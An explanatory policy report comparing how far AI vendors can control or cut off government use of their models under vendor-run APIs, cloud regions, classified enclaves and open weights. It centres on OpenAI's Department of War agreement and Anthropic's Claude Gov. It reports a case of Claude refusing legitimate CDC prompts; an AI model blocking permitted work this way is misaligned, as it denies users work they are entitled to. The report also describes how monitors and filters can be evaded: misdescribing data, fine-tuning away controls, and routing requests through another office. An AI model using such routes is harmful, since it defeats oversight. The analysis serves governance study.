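# What an AI Vendor Can Do When Branches of Government Conflict: Vendor-Run APIs Compared with Government-Hosted Model Weights

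## Background: running an AI model and defying a court or legislature

A government that uses an AI model usually gets it from a private company. The company that trained the model (the vendor) may run it on machines it controls and answer the government's requests from there, or it may give the government a copy to run on a network the vendor cannot reach. The choice usually depends on price, speed and secrecy. But if a court forbids a government programme that relies on the model and the agency carries on anyway, the choice may also determine whether the vendor can stop the work. Most of the evidence on this problem is American and dates from 2025 and 2026.

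### What it takes to run a model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. A large model's file can fit on a portable drive even if the model is far too big for an ordinary laptop to run. Anyone with the file and enough specialised chips can usually run the model without contacting the company that made it.

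Running a model is called inference. When an official asks for a summary of a forty-page case file, the computer turns the text into numbers and uses the model's weights in a long series of calculations to produce a likely next fragment of a word. It adds that fragment to the text and repeats the process hundreds of times until the summary is complete.

An API (application programming interface) is a set format in which one program sends requests to another. When the vendor runs the model behind an API, the official's forty pages travel over a network to the vendor's system, which runs the inference and sends back only the summary. The agency never holds the weights. The data centre often belongs to a cloud operator such as Amazon or Microsoft, from which the vendor may rent computers.

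An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks. In a locked server room in a military building, for example, a cleared employee might carry in software updates on a disk. If the model's weights are stored in that room, the vendor cannot see what officials ask the model or send it commands remotely.

A vendor can put safeguards inside a model or around it. The safeguards around it, called the safety stack, are the filters, monitors and rules that operate while people use the model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one fairly concretely. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) OpenAI wrote that it would serve the department's classified work only from the cloud, run the safety stack itself, and keep updating its "classifiers", programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and flag apparent breaches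 of the rules. OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved, and no model would go onto "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. This is OpenAI's own account of the contract, with excerpts from the text, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI believes it controls than of how the arrangement works in practice.

During training, the vendor rewards the model for declining certain requests, so a user who asks for a nerve-agent recipe tends to get a refusal. Even a copy in an air-gapped room has this tendency because it is part of the weights, but the filters are missing unless someone installs them there. A vendor can leave out the refusal training, though OpenAI also said that it was not giving the department "non-safety trained models".

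The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", with some listed limits. That works well enough while everyone agrees on what the law is. If a judge rules a programme illegal and the agency insists the judge is wrong, the vendor cannot tell from that wording alone whose view counts.

### How courts and Congress enforce their decisions

In the United States, Congress passes laws and controls spending, the executive (the president and the agencies) carries out the laws, and the courts decide disputes about what the law requires. An interbranch conflict, as used here, is a dispute in which the executive defies a court's order or a decision of Congress. For example, an agency might continue a programme after a judge has enjoined it (ordered the agency to stop), or carry on an activity that Congress has forbidden or defunded. The term does not include cases where the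 executive obeys a ruling while appealing it, or continues a programme because a higher court has suspended the order.

*Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, separates court orders that act on a policy from those that act on the government. A court can declare a policy unlawful, postpone it or set it aside. It can also issue an injunction, which requires an agency or official to do something or to stop. An injunction may be permanent, or it may be temporary, to prevent short-term harm or keep things as they are while the case continues. Only someone who disobeys an injunction risks contempt of court. So after a court rules against a programme, the people who run it may face no penalty for continuing, at least until the judge adds an injunction.

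When officials break an injunction, the judge may first grant a motion to enforce it, which restates the duty and carries no sanction. The next step is contempt. In civil contempt, the judge can fine or jail someone until they comply. Criminal contempt is a punishment, and it needs a prosecutor if the contempt was committed outside the courtroom. The judge generally has to ask a government lawyer to bring the case and must appoint another lawyer if the government declines. The president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt. Nicholas Parrillo's 2018 survey of such proceedings, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, found that courts rarely fine or jail federal officials and that appeals courts often halt these sanctions.

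The US Marshals make the arrests, and they work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive. A statute requires them to carry out all lawful court orders, and Parrillo found that presidents had historically complied with the courts and had not told the marshals to stand down. The worry is that a president might. Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, thinks people exaggerate the courts' helplessness. Before anyone has to be arrested, judges can fine officials personally, strip them of immunity and impose professional sanctions. If the marshals refuse to act, a judge can appoint deputies who will. That seems right, but someone still has to collect the fines, and courts have rarely used the power to appoint deputies. Noll himself predicts only that these fights will be long and contested, not that courts will win them.

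Congress is in an even weaker position. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, refuse to confirm nominees, impeach officials and withhold money. But a new law restricting an agency needs the president's signature or enough votes in both chambers to override a veto, so an executive that is already ignoring Congress can also block many of the remedies. Congress can refuse an agency all funding without the president's signature, but that is a blunt way to stop one programme. Subpoenas to executive officials are also hard to enforce. Garvey (2019), in *Congressional Subpoenas*, suggested that the House or Senate might revive its "long-dormant" inherent contempt power, which lets a chamber punish defiance without a prosecutor. Legislators also have no direct part in enforcing a court's injunction in a case to which they are not parties, and they may not want one, because Congress sometimes agrees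 with the executive's reading of the law rather than the judge's.

Neither branch runs the agencies, then. A programme stops when the officials in charge of it decide that they have to stop it.

### Disputes over compliance in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent dispute is unresolved. On 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, a federal trial judge in Washington, barred the Trump administration from transferring groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador under an eighteenth-century law. He also gave a spoken order to turn the planes around. Two planeloads of people whom the order protected still ended up in a Salvadoran prison. On 7 April the Supreme Court vacated the order on procedural grounds. Nine days later Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt, on the principle that people must obey even a mistaken court order until a court reverses it.

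An appeals court threw out that finding. In November 2025, the full appeals court voted 8 to 3 not to revive it, though several of its judges wrote that Boasberg could resume his inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025). He did, and the Associated Press' *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation of deportation flights* (2026) reports that a divided three-judge panel told him to stop in April 2026. By June, the full court had set aside the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the matter, according to Eakin's *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* reports that at the hearing in late September, the government's lawyer maintained that the government "did comply with the order". Eighteen months after the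 flights, the defiance was still only alleged, and the judges were still arguing over whether Boasberg could finish his inquiry.

The defiance that courts have found looks less dramatic. In November 2026 Judge Charlotte Sweeney held officials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in contempt for re-detaining people whom judges had ordered released. KUNC's *ICE 'made a mockery of court orders' in Colorado, federal judge says* (2026) reports that one man took only a few steps before officers detained him again. Over six weeks, ICE held at least 18 people in the state too long or detained them again within minutes of release. An ICE manager testified that her supervisor had told her she could re-detain people. The supervisor said he had heard of a policy in Minnesota. Sweeney imposed no penalty because the officials had stopped.

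Other judges have responded more or less severely. In Pennsylvania, a judge held three senior officials in civil contempt after a similar re-arrest (Boyle, 2026, *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*). A Minnesota judge fined a government lawyer $500 for each day that a released man went without his identity documents, apparently the first sanction of a federal attorney in the president's second term (Cole and Sneed, 2026, *Minnesota judge holds federal attorney in civil contempt*). The lawyer, a military attorney on loan to an overwhelmed office, blamed the caseload. A Texas judge found that officials had deported a man to Honduras in breach of an order, but did not hold them in contempt because he accepted that they had not meant to break it (The Daily Beast, *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures*).

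In April 2025, Judge John McConnell found that the administration was withholding disaster money from at least 19 states despite his injunction. Congress had already appropriated the money, so the dispute involved its decisions as well as the court's. The New Republic's *The Trump Administration Just Violated Another Court Order* reports that the administration said it was setting up a new review process. The article is openly hostile to the president, but the Congressional Research Service also records that the court granted the states' motion to enforce.

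The Associated Press' *Trump flexes executive power with unprecedented flouting of lower court rulings* (2026) counted at least 31 lawsuits in the administration's first 15 months in which trial judges ruled that it was violating an order. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. In 15 of the 31, higher courts allowed the underlying policy, limited the trial judge's response to the violation, or both. The White House answered that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it would keep complying with "lawful" ones. The reversals are a fair point about the quality of some of the orders. The promise to comply with "lawful" rulings is more troubling, because it leaves the executive to decide which rulings are lawful. On Boasberg's principle, a later win also does not excuse earlier disobedience.

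Larger totals come from habeas cases, in which a person in custody asks a judge to rule on whether the detention is legal. The updated edition of Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) lists 34 cases of judicial concern over noncompliance and adds at least 740 habeas cases from Watt's *Immigration Habeas Tracker* (2026). "Concern" is a looser test than a formal finding. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* uses a stricter test and includes a case only after a person has checked that a judge found a violation of a specific order. Totals also depend on whether one counts cases or violations. The Daily Beast notes that a Minnesota judge documented 210 violations in 143 cases.

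None of these figures measures deliberate defiance. The habeas violations include late filings and unreturned property, and they occurred during a surge in litigation. By The Daily Beast's count, immigration-related petitions rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 in January 2026. The record does indicate that noncompliance is frequent and that the government usually denies it, reinterprets the order or blames the workload. Officials will probably never announce that they are ignoring a court, so a vendor can't rely on such an announcement.

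### Three questions and three kinds of act

Suppose an immigration agency uses a vendor's model to pick people for arrest, a judge enjoins the programme, and the agency continues it anyway. Whether the vendor can technically intervene depends on who holds the weights and who can cut off access. A contract may allow the vendor to suspend service, or a court may require it to. The executive can retaliate if the vendor acts, as Anthropic learned in its dispute with the Department of War. The agency may also switch to another company's model the same week, so the vendor could suffer retaliation without stopping the arrests.

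The answers depend on what the vendor is doing. It might be obeying a court order that names it, such as an order to stop serving the arrest programme or to preserve its records. A vendor that refused such an order would itself be defying the court.

The vendor might instead be acting on a ruling that names only the government. A vendor would most likely be in this position, since the orders in the disputes above were all directed at the government. Whether such an order binds the vendor depends on the rules about when an injunction covers outsiders who help the party it names. If it does not, the vendor can still cite the judge's decision as its reason for withdrawing, but that reason may not last. The Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's March 2025 order after 23 days, so a company that had cut off service because of it would have lost its justification.

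Finally, the vendor might act on its own view of the law before any court has ruled. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Unless a judge had already found a breach, OpenAI would be relying on its own legal judgment. The vendor may well be right, but it would no longer be taking a court's side against the executive. The objection that a private company should not overrule an elected government is much stronger here than when a company follows a judge's order.

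## Finding out who holds the weights, the switches and the logs

To find out whether a vendor could stop an immigration agency from using its model, someone has to check who controls each part of the deployment, because the model's name isn't enough to tell. That person might work for the agency, the vendor, an inspector general or a congressional committee, and only some of them can demand to see the contract.

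*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists six things a state should control itself so that its armed forces don't depend on a supplier's goodwill: which outputs may inform which actions, how the system divides tasks among models, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who approves the final action. A vendor may have leverage wherever the state doesn't control one of these, so the list is also a starting point for mapping vendor power. The paper is conceptual, though, and its list omits who owns the computers and who can disconnect them. A practical map needs nine control points: custody of the weights, the computing hardware, login credentials, the network path, filters, request logs, version changes, the right to retrain the model, and support staff.

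A reviewer can find out who holds the weights, the switches and the logs by asking who could change each of them immediately without anyone else's help. The candidates are usually the agency, the vendor and the cloud operator, and sometimes a contractor in between. The reviewer can look for the answer in the contract and the technical documentation, then test it on the running system if possible. A vendor may have a contractual right to cut off a service but no technical means of doing so.

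### Checking the nine control points

An inquiry can start with who owns the storage account that contains the weights and, if the file is encrypted, who has the key. An agency that must fetch a key from the vendor each time it starts the model doesn't really have custody. Control of the hardware is a separate question, because an agency can own a copy of the weights but rent the chips, and the owner of a data centre can normally turn off the machines. The most convincing test is a drill in which the agency disconnects both the vendor and the data centre's owner, then tries to start the model from a full shutdown.

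An agency usually decides which of its employees may sign in, but the company that runs the service decides whether the agency has an account at all. It helps to ask for the list of administrator accounts and who can suspend the agency's whole account rather than a single user.

An agency that can use a model while blocking the vendor's main domains may still depend on the vendor. Claude for Government is a service for public bodies built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, an administrator can block every address under Anthropic's two main domains and still sign in and use the model. The traffic goes to a dedicated address under another domain. A better check is to list every outside address the software contacts and identify who runs the machine at each one. This would also reveal a smaller dependency: sessions for coding and longer tasks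 won't start unless the computer can reach an Anthropic download server or the agency has used the offline installer.

Users can't easily tell a filter from a trained-in refusal, although a filter often blocks the request and returns an error, while a refusal arrives as ordinary text from the model. If there is a filter, it is worth finding out who can edit its rules and who can grant exceptions. Microsoft checks prompts and answers in real time on Azure, its cloud service, and its staff may analyse them for signs of abuse, but some customers can apply to have the abuse monitoring modified. If Microsoft has approved such a change for an agency, the standard documentation would describe a stricter system than the one the agency has.

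The party that stores request logs may not be the one that reads them. Anthropic is phasing in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan them for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that alerts go straight to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them. This arrangement is sensible for a bank worried about stolen passwords, but if an agency's own leaders ordered the misuse, the alerts would go to those same leaders.

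Recording the model's exact identifier and running the same few hundred test requests every week can help detect version changes. Models vary from run to run, so one odd answer proves little. A jump in refusals while the identifier stays the same suggests that someone has changed a filter or a hidden instruction. Wei and Shu recommend that the state secure the right to freeze a version and to return to an earlier one. A vendor that grants those rights gives up some leverage.

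The right to retrain matters because, as Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training*, fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller set of examples) removes the controls inside a model, though controls on the platform around it can survive. A customer doesn't always need the weights file to fine-tune a model, since cloud operators sell fine-tuning as a service, so it is worth checking which features the customer can use as well as what the licence allows.

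Software diagrams leave out support staff, but vendor engineers working inside an agency may notice misuse that no log captures, and a complicated system may not run for long after they leave. An assessment should therefore cover who employs each person with access to the system, what clearance that person has, and what they can see during a repair. In the government regions run by AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), some descriptive data about a customer's custom models may leave the region, but only when the customer asks AWS to investigate a fault.

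### Five arrangements

Claude for Government is the closest of the five to a vendor's own API. Anthropic is the contracting and billing party, according to its *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*, so an agency needs no separate deal with a cloud company. But the service runs on a platform owned by Palantir, a defence and data contractor, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*. Anthropic's ordinary API lacks the federal security certification that many agencies need. In the government version, transcripts stay on the user's computer and the service records only metadata about each request. Anthropic could probably cut off an agency's access, but it would have trouble learning from its own records what the agency had been doing.

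Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud is an example of a vendor's model sold through an operator's government region. Bedrock offers models from several vendors, and GovCloud is a pair of American regions for government and regulated customers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the vendor delivers its model, and AWS copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates. The vendor can't enter those accounts, so it can't see the logs, the prompts or the answers. Because the agency doesn't manage any machines, the service looks to it like a vendor-run API, even though the vendor has already handed the model over to Amazon.

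Anthropic can still attach conditions to models that AWS hosts. AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud in September and noted that Anthropic had designated the model a Covered Model, a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says these rules "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds, and AWS enforces them on its own. AWS's *Data retention*, from the European edition of its documentation, says customers must permit human review by AWS before using Fable 5.1, or Bedrock will reject their requests. AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and doesn't pass them to Anthropic, but Anthropic decides which customers may be exempt. Anthropic also says its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic. If no content reaches Anthropic, those classifiers presumably run inside AWS's accounts, where AWS could turn them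 off.

Every check should be dated, because data-sharing arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that customers who used the earlier Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let their data leave AWS's security boundary. By October, AWS was describing such sharing as a legacy setting with no effect. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still have customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review data from these models, so the contract seems to allow more than the system currently does. An administrator can query Bedrock for the current setting and the settings each model accepts. AWS applies the setting by region, so a GovCloud customer should run the query in GovCloud. Claude for Government raises a similar question, because Anthropic applies the 30-day rule on every platform that offers a Covered Model, which is hard to reconcile with a service that keeps no content.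 An agency using a Covered Model there should ask Anthropic which rule prevails.

OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War is the published example of a classified cloud where the vendor still runs the safety stack. In its account of the agreement, OpenAI doesn't name the cloud operator or say who holds the weights. These are the two questions to press, because whoever controls the machines and the weights might be able to keep the model running without OpenAI's filters.

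Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, is the best-documented example of a static model delivered into a classified enclave. The models run through Bedrock in AWS's classified regions. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). By August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked access. It's less clear that the government holds the weights. AWS states that it owns one deployment account per vendor in every region where Bedrock is available, which appears to include the classified regions, though a classified contract may provide otherwise. The weights may well have gone from Anthropic to AWS, and only a copy running on the government's own machines would remove both companies from the arrangement.

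That is possible with openly published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. An agency downloads the file and runs it on its own hardware, so OpenAI cannot cut off its access or read its logs. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give a government the firmest control because no vendor can withdraw them by changing its API policy. He's right about withdrawal, but the agency still needs chips, engineers and security fixes, and the suppliers of those may have leverage too.

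An open model also gives the agency this independence only if the agency runs it itself. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists gpt-oss among the models that AWS serves from GovCloud, and an agency that uses it there depends on AWS much as it would with Claude. The logs differ, though. AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts the gpt-oss models from that rule, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

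In the table, "probably" marks an inference from the documentation, and "unstated" marks a question that the company's published account leaves open.

| Control point | Vendor's own service (Claude for Government) | Operator's government region (Claude on Bedrock in GovCloud) | Classified cloud with vendor's safety stack (OpenAI for the Department of War) | Static model in a classified enclave (Claude Gov in AWS's classified regions) | Downloaded open weights (gpt-oss on government machines) |
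|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unstated | AWS | Unstated | Probably AWS | Government |
| Hardware | Probably Palantir or its cloud supplier | AWS | Cloud operator, unnamed | AWS | Government |
| Logins | Agency for its users; probably Anthropic for the service | Agency for its users; AWS for the account | Unstated | Agency for its users; probably AWS for the account | Government |
| Network path | Agency to a dedicated service address | Agency to AWS | Open to OpenAI's updates; details unstated | Classified network with no link to Anthropic | Government network |
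| Filters | Probably Anthropic | AWS, partly on Anthropic's terms | OpenAI | Unstated; Anthropic can't change them remotely | Government, if it installs any |
| Request logs | Content on users' computers; metadata with the service | AWS, for up to 30 days with Fable 5.1 | Unstated; OpenAI's classifiers check the traffic | Not Anthropic; probably AWS or the agency | Government |
| Version changes | Anthropic supplies; agency picks from the list | Anthropic supplies; AWS installs | OpenAI for the safety stack; unstated for the model | Anthropic supplies; government can test first | Government |
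| Retraining | Unstated | Through AWS, where it offers this for the model | Unstated | Depends on the contract | Government |
| Support staff | Anthropic | AWS | Cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers | AWS; Anthropic's role unstated | Government or its contractors |
| Vendor access, as documented | Can't view conversations | No access to accounts, logs or prompts | Runs and updates classifiers | No visibility and no kill switch | None needed |

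### "Government cloud" doesn't mean government-held weights

"Government cloud" usually means a government-specific version of a company's existing product, not servers that the government owns. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, uses "gov cloud" in this sense. In AWS GovCloud, the accounts that contain the models belong to AWS, and an agency that uses Claude there would have no copy of the model weights to keep if AWS ended the service.

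An investigator also can't assume that a system is air-gapped just because it runs in a government cloud. Microsoft, for example, connects Azure Government directly to its commercial network, with routes to the internet and to Microsoft's corporate network, and adds extra protections at the boundary.

Security certificates are also a poor guide to this, because they determine what data may enter a system and how well the provider must protect it, not who may turn the system off. FedRAMP High is the level for the most sensitive unclassified federal data. In 2026 FedRAMP renamed its levels as classes, and High became Class D. The Defense Department adds its own Impact Levels, with Levels 4 and 5 covering sensitive unclassified information and Level 6 covering information classified as Secret. Anthropic points out that the certificates apply to cloud services and that a model is a software component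 inside one. *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), published by Anthropic, shows that Claude became available for work at Levels 4 and 5 through AWS's government regions.

The levels do affect access. A Level 6 system sits on a classified network, so the vendor's staff need clearances and can't support it from an ordinary office. OpenAI's arrangement suggests that a vendor that meets those conditions can stay involved. AWS has each model in GovCloud authorised separately, so Anthropic can't simply push a new version to government customers on release day. A FedRAMP certificate doesn't oblige any agency to use the service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) distinguishes the certificate from an "authorization to operate", which an individual agency grants. An agency can presumably withdraw that approval while the certificate stays in place.

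### The operator may have the off switch

On Bedrock, AWS reserves the power to suspend a customer's access to any model, or to Bedrock as a whole, if the customer breaks the applicable terms or doesn't answer questions about its use. AWS's automated checks also look for breaches of the model vendors' own policies, so a vendor can have its policies enforced, but through AWS. If a judge enjoined the arrest programme and Anthropic wanted Claude out of it, Anthropic would probably have to rely on a right in its contract with AWS or persuade AWS to act, and AWS has its own government business to protect.

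AWS can close an agency's account without reading its prompts. Its marketing can obscure this by advertising "zero operator access" for models in GovCloud. The phrase refers to the privacy of customers' data, and AWS makes exceptions even to that for abuse detection.

Ansari treats the developer that trains a model and the deployer that serves it as separate roles, either of which might be the adversary. He rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state acting as the deployer. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a government that runs the model can remove any filter it dislikes. When AWS is the deployer, a separate company could at least refuse to remove the filter.

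The operator can also cut off more than the vendor can. AWS offers Claude, its own Nova models and others in GovCloud through a single API, with no extra procurement. If Anthropic persuaded AWS to withdraw Claude from the arrest programme, the agency could send the same requests to another model with the same login. If AWS suspended the agency's access to Bedrock, the agency would lose every model there at once.

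## What the vendor can do when it runs the model

A vendor that runs the model on its own system can do much more than turn it on or off. Suppose the immigration agency sends requests straight to the vendor, and keeps using the model to pick people for arrest after a judge has enjoined the programme. The agency probably also uses the model to translate letters and summarise case files, which no judge has objected to. Ideally the vendor would block the requests for arrest lists and keep serving the others. Whether it can depends mostly on what it knows about each request.

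### Six acts, from narrow to broad

The vendor can start by monitoring requests. A request normally has to reach the model as readable text, so the vendor's software can scan it on arrival even if the vendor keeps no copy. Ansari found that the large providers already measure the length of each request and tie it to an authenticated account. An automatic scan takes seconds at most, though a person may need days to work out what a batch of flagged requests was for. Monitoring disrupts nothing and may give the vendor grounds for stronger action, but the vendor can misread what it finds. A table of names, addresses and immigration statuses might be an arrest list or a list of people whom the judge has just ordered the agency to release.

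The vendor can block one category of request by adding a filter. A rule that looks for certain phrases could go live within minutes, while a new classifier needs examples and testing and would probably take days or longer. Filters work best when the forbidden content looks much the same whoever asks for it, like a nerve-agent recipe. Injunctions rarely forbid something so easy to recognize. A judge might forbid the arrests in only one state, or only for people with pending asylum claims, and a request to rank 500 files may not mention the state or anyone's asylum status.

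Filters and refusals also block lawful work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, attributes the refusals to the CDC's use of the general commercial model instead of one tailored to government. The court didn't describe the prompts. But questions about dangerous germs that would be alarming from a stranger are routine at the CDC, so a safeguard that can't tell who is asking will probably misjudge some of them.

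Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness. The government's lawyers still brought up the incident repeatedly when they defended the measures against Anthropic, so a vendor that blocks lawful work by accident can expect the executive branch to raise it in later disputes.

The vendor can act more broadly by replacing the model with another version or changing its standing instructions, the text the vendor's software places before every user's request. Adding an instruction not to rank people for arrest takes minutes, but switching versions takes longer if the agency has to test its other software with the new one. The vendor can make either change without reading any requests, but the change affects everyone who uses the model unless the vendor can limit it to one account. The agency's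 lawyers, for example, might find that the model won't summarise an arrest report.

Changing the model is also the act that looks most like sabotage, especially if the vendor does it quietly and officials keep trusting the worse answers. In March 2026 Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, warned in a memo that Anthropic might alter Claude's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this to Claude Gov, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, but a vendor that runs the model can. The vendor would be wise to announce any change, and the reason for it, beforehand.

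A vendor can limit how many requests an agency sends without knowing what they contain. Vendors already cap each account's requests per minute, for billing and to prevent overload, and software that exceeds the cap gets an error and has to try again later. Ansari records that Anthropic's standard caps run from 50 requests a minute for new customers to 4,000 for its highest standard tier. At one request per file, an agency could screen a million files in a little over four hours at the higher cap and in two weeks at the lower one. A list of 200 names for tomorrow's arrests would take only four minutes at the lower cap, so a cap would slow mass screening far more than work on a short target list. It would also delay any lawful bulk work on the same account.

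The vendor might instead suspend one office. Vendors grant access by organisation, project and key (a long password that a program sends with each request), and they can revoke a key almost immediately. This could be the most precise option if the arrest programme has its own key and the vendor knows which one it is. If a contractor's software sends the whole agency's requests through a single key, the vendor cannot suspend one office separately. A suspended office will also lose the model for its lawful work, and it may ask a neighbouring office to run its requests.

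Ending all service is about as fast, subject to whatever notice the contract requires, and the vendor can do it without seeing how the model is being used. But it stops lawful uses along with unlawful ones. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Department of War's platform for unclassified AI work, had more than a million users within two months, and that the department had arranged to add a custom version of ChatGPT to it. Withdrawing a model from such a system over one unlawful programme would interrupt the work of many people who had nothing to do with that programme.

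The work might continue even if the vendor closes its service, since agencies can often change vendors quickly. They may not even need to change models. When OpenAI still banned military use, the Pentagon had access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which wasn't subject to the same policies, according to TechRadar. A vendor that closes its own service therefore has to check whether anyone else is licensed to sell the model.

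### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI claims it kept several of these powers inside a classified system. It reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It published an account of the terms the next day and added more terms on 2 March.

OpenAI announced that the department would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract wording it published is narrower, and mostly forbids what the law or the department's own policy already forbids. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a person to approve. Any handling of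 private information for intelligence must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with a list of statutes and directives. The department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, or for domestic law enforcement except as the law permits.

The March additions go somewhat further on surveillance. They bar the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and they record the department's understanding that this ban covers "deliberate" tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agencies would need "a follow-on modification",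 which sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement.

The exclusion of the intelligence agencies doesn't appear in the two clauses that OpenAI published. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, said he didn't believe the exclusion was in the contract. Carson isn't neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the clause.

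OpenAI and its critics also disagree about whether a later change in the rules would loosen the contract's limits. OpenAI says it wouldn't, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) replied that nothing in the published terms would stop the department from changing its policies. The critic seems to be right, at least on the published text. The only departmental policy cited by date is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The contract otherwise refers to "applicable" directives and to whatever department policy requires, which could easily include a policy written next year.

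### Are OpenAI's limits enforceable?

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were, because it serves the model only from the cloud, runs the safety stack and keeps cleared staff involved. The comparison is probably fair, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for military work was purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Claude Gov included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. OpenAI has at least reserved the right to run blocking filters.

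It is much less clear what OpenAI's staff can see. The company wrote that its set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, but it didn't explain whether the classifiers' alerts reach its staff, whether staff can open the prompts behind an alert, or how long the records are kept. On a classified network, even a cleared engineer normally needs a work reason to look at particular material. It also matters who operates the cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* notes that OpenAI wasn't yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, though OpenAI and Amazon had just announced a partnership.

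Even reading every prompt might not be enough. In a leaked memo to employees, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a model lacks information about whether a person will review its output, whether the data it is given concerns Americans or foreigners, and whether those people agreed to share it. He added that users can often get around a refusal just by misdescribing the data. The Decoder reports that he judged such safeguards to be perhaps "20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work.

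Amodei had just lost the government's business to OpenAI, and his memo drew criticism even from people who had sympathised with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). His percentages are plainly a guess, but his point about missing context is still a good one. An analyst might upload a table of phone locations and ask which phones visited the same three addresses. If the table doesn't include the owners' nationality, neither a classifier nor an OpenAI engineer can tell from the request whether the department is tracking Americans.

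The wording of the contract makes this harder. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government usually regards its collection of Americans' data as incidental, even when it buys huge datasets that it knows will include them. It also treats "surveillance" as the act of collecting data, so searching for an American in records it already has doesn't count. OpenAI might therefore flag a search that the department considers consistent with the contract. Laperruque also asks what would stop an excluded intelligence agency from having another part of the department run its requests. An agency whose account was suspended could use the same workaround.

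The weapons limit is easier to check, because part of it depends on where the model runs. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and it doesn't supply models for that use. This rules out a weapon that runs OpenAI's model on board, but someone could still use the cloud model to choose targets and pass the list to a drone that runs other software. OpenAI would have to detect that from the requests.

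Later disclosures give some idea of where OpenAI's cleared staff work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees use the system and allows the engineers to be deployed to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer there could learn a good deal about what the model is used for. But the engineer's main job is to make the system work for the customer, and secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell at OpenAI.

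The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which may well explain what OpenAI can monitor, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released on Google and xAI. That proves little, because the government hadn't yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.
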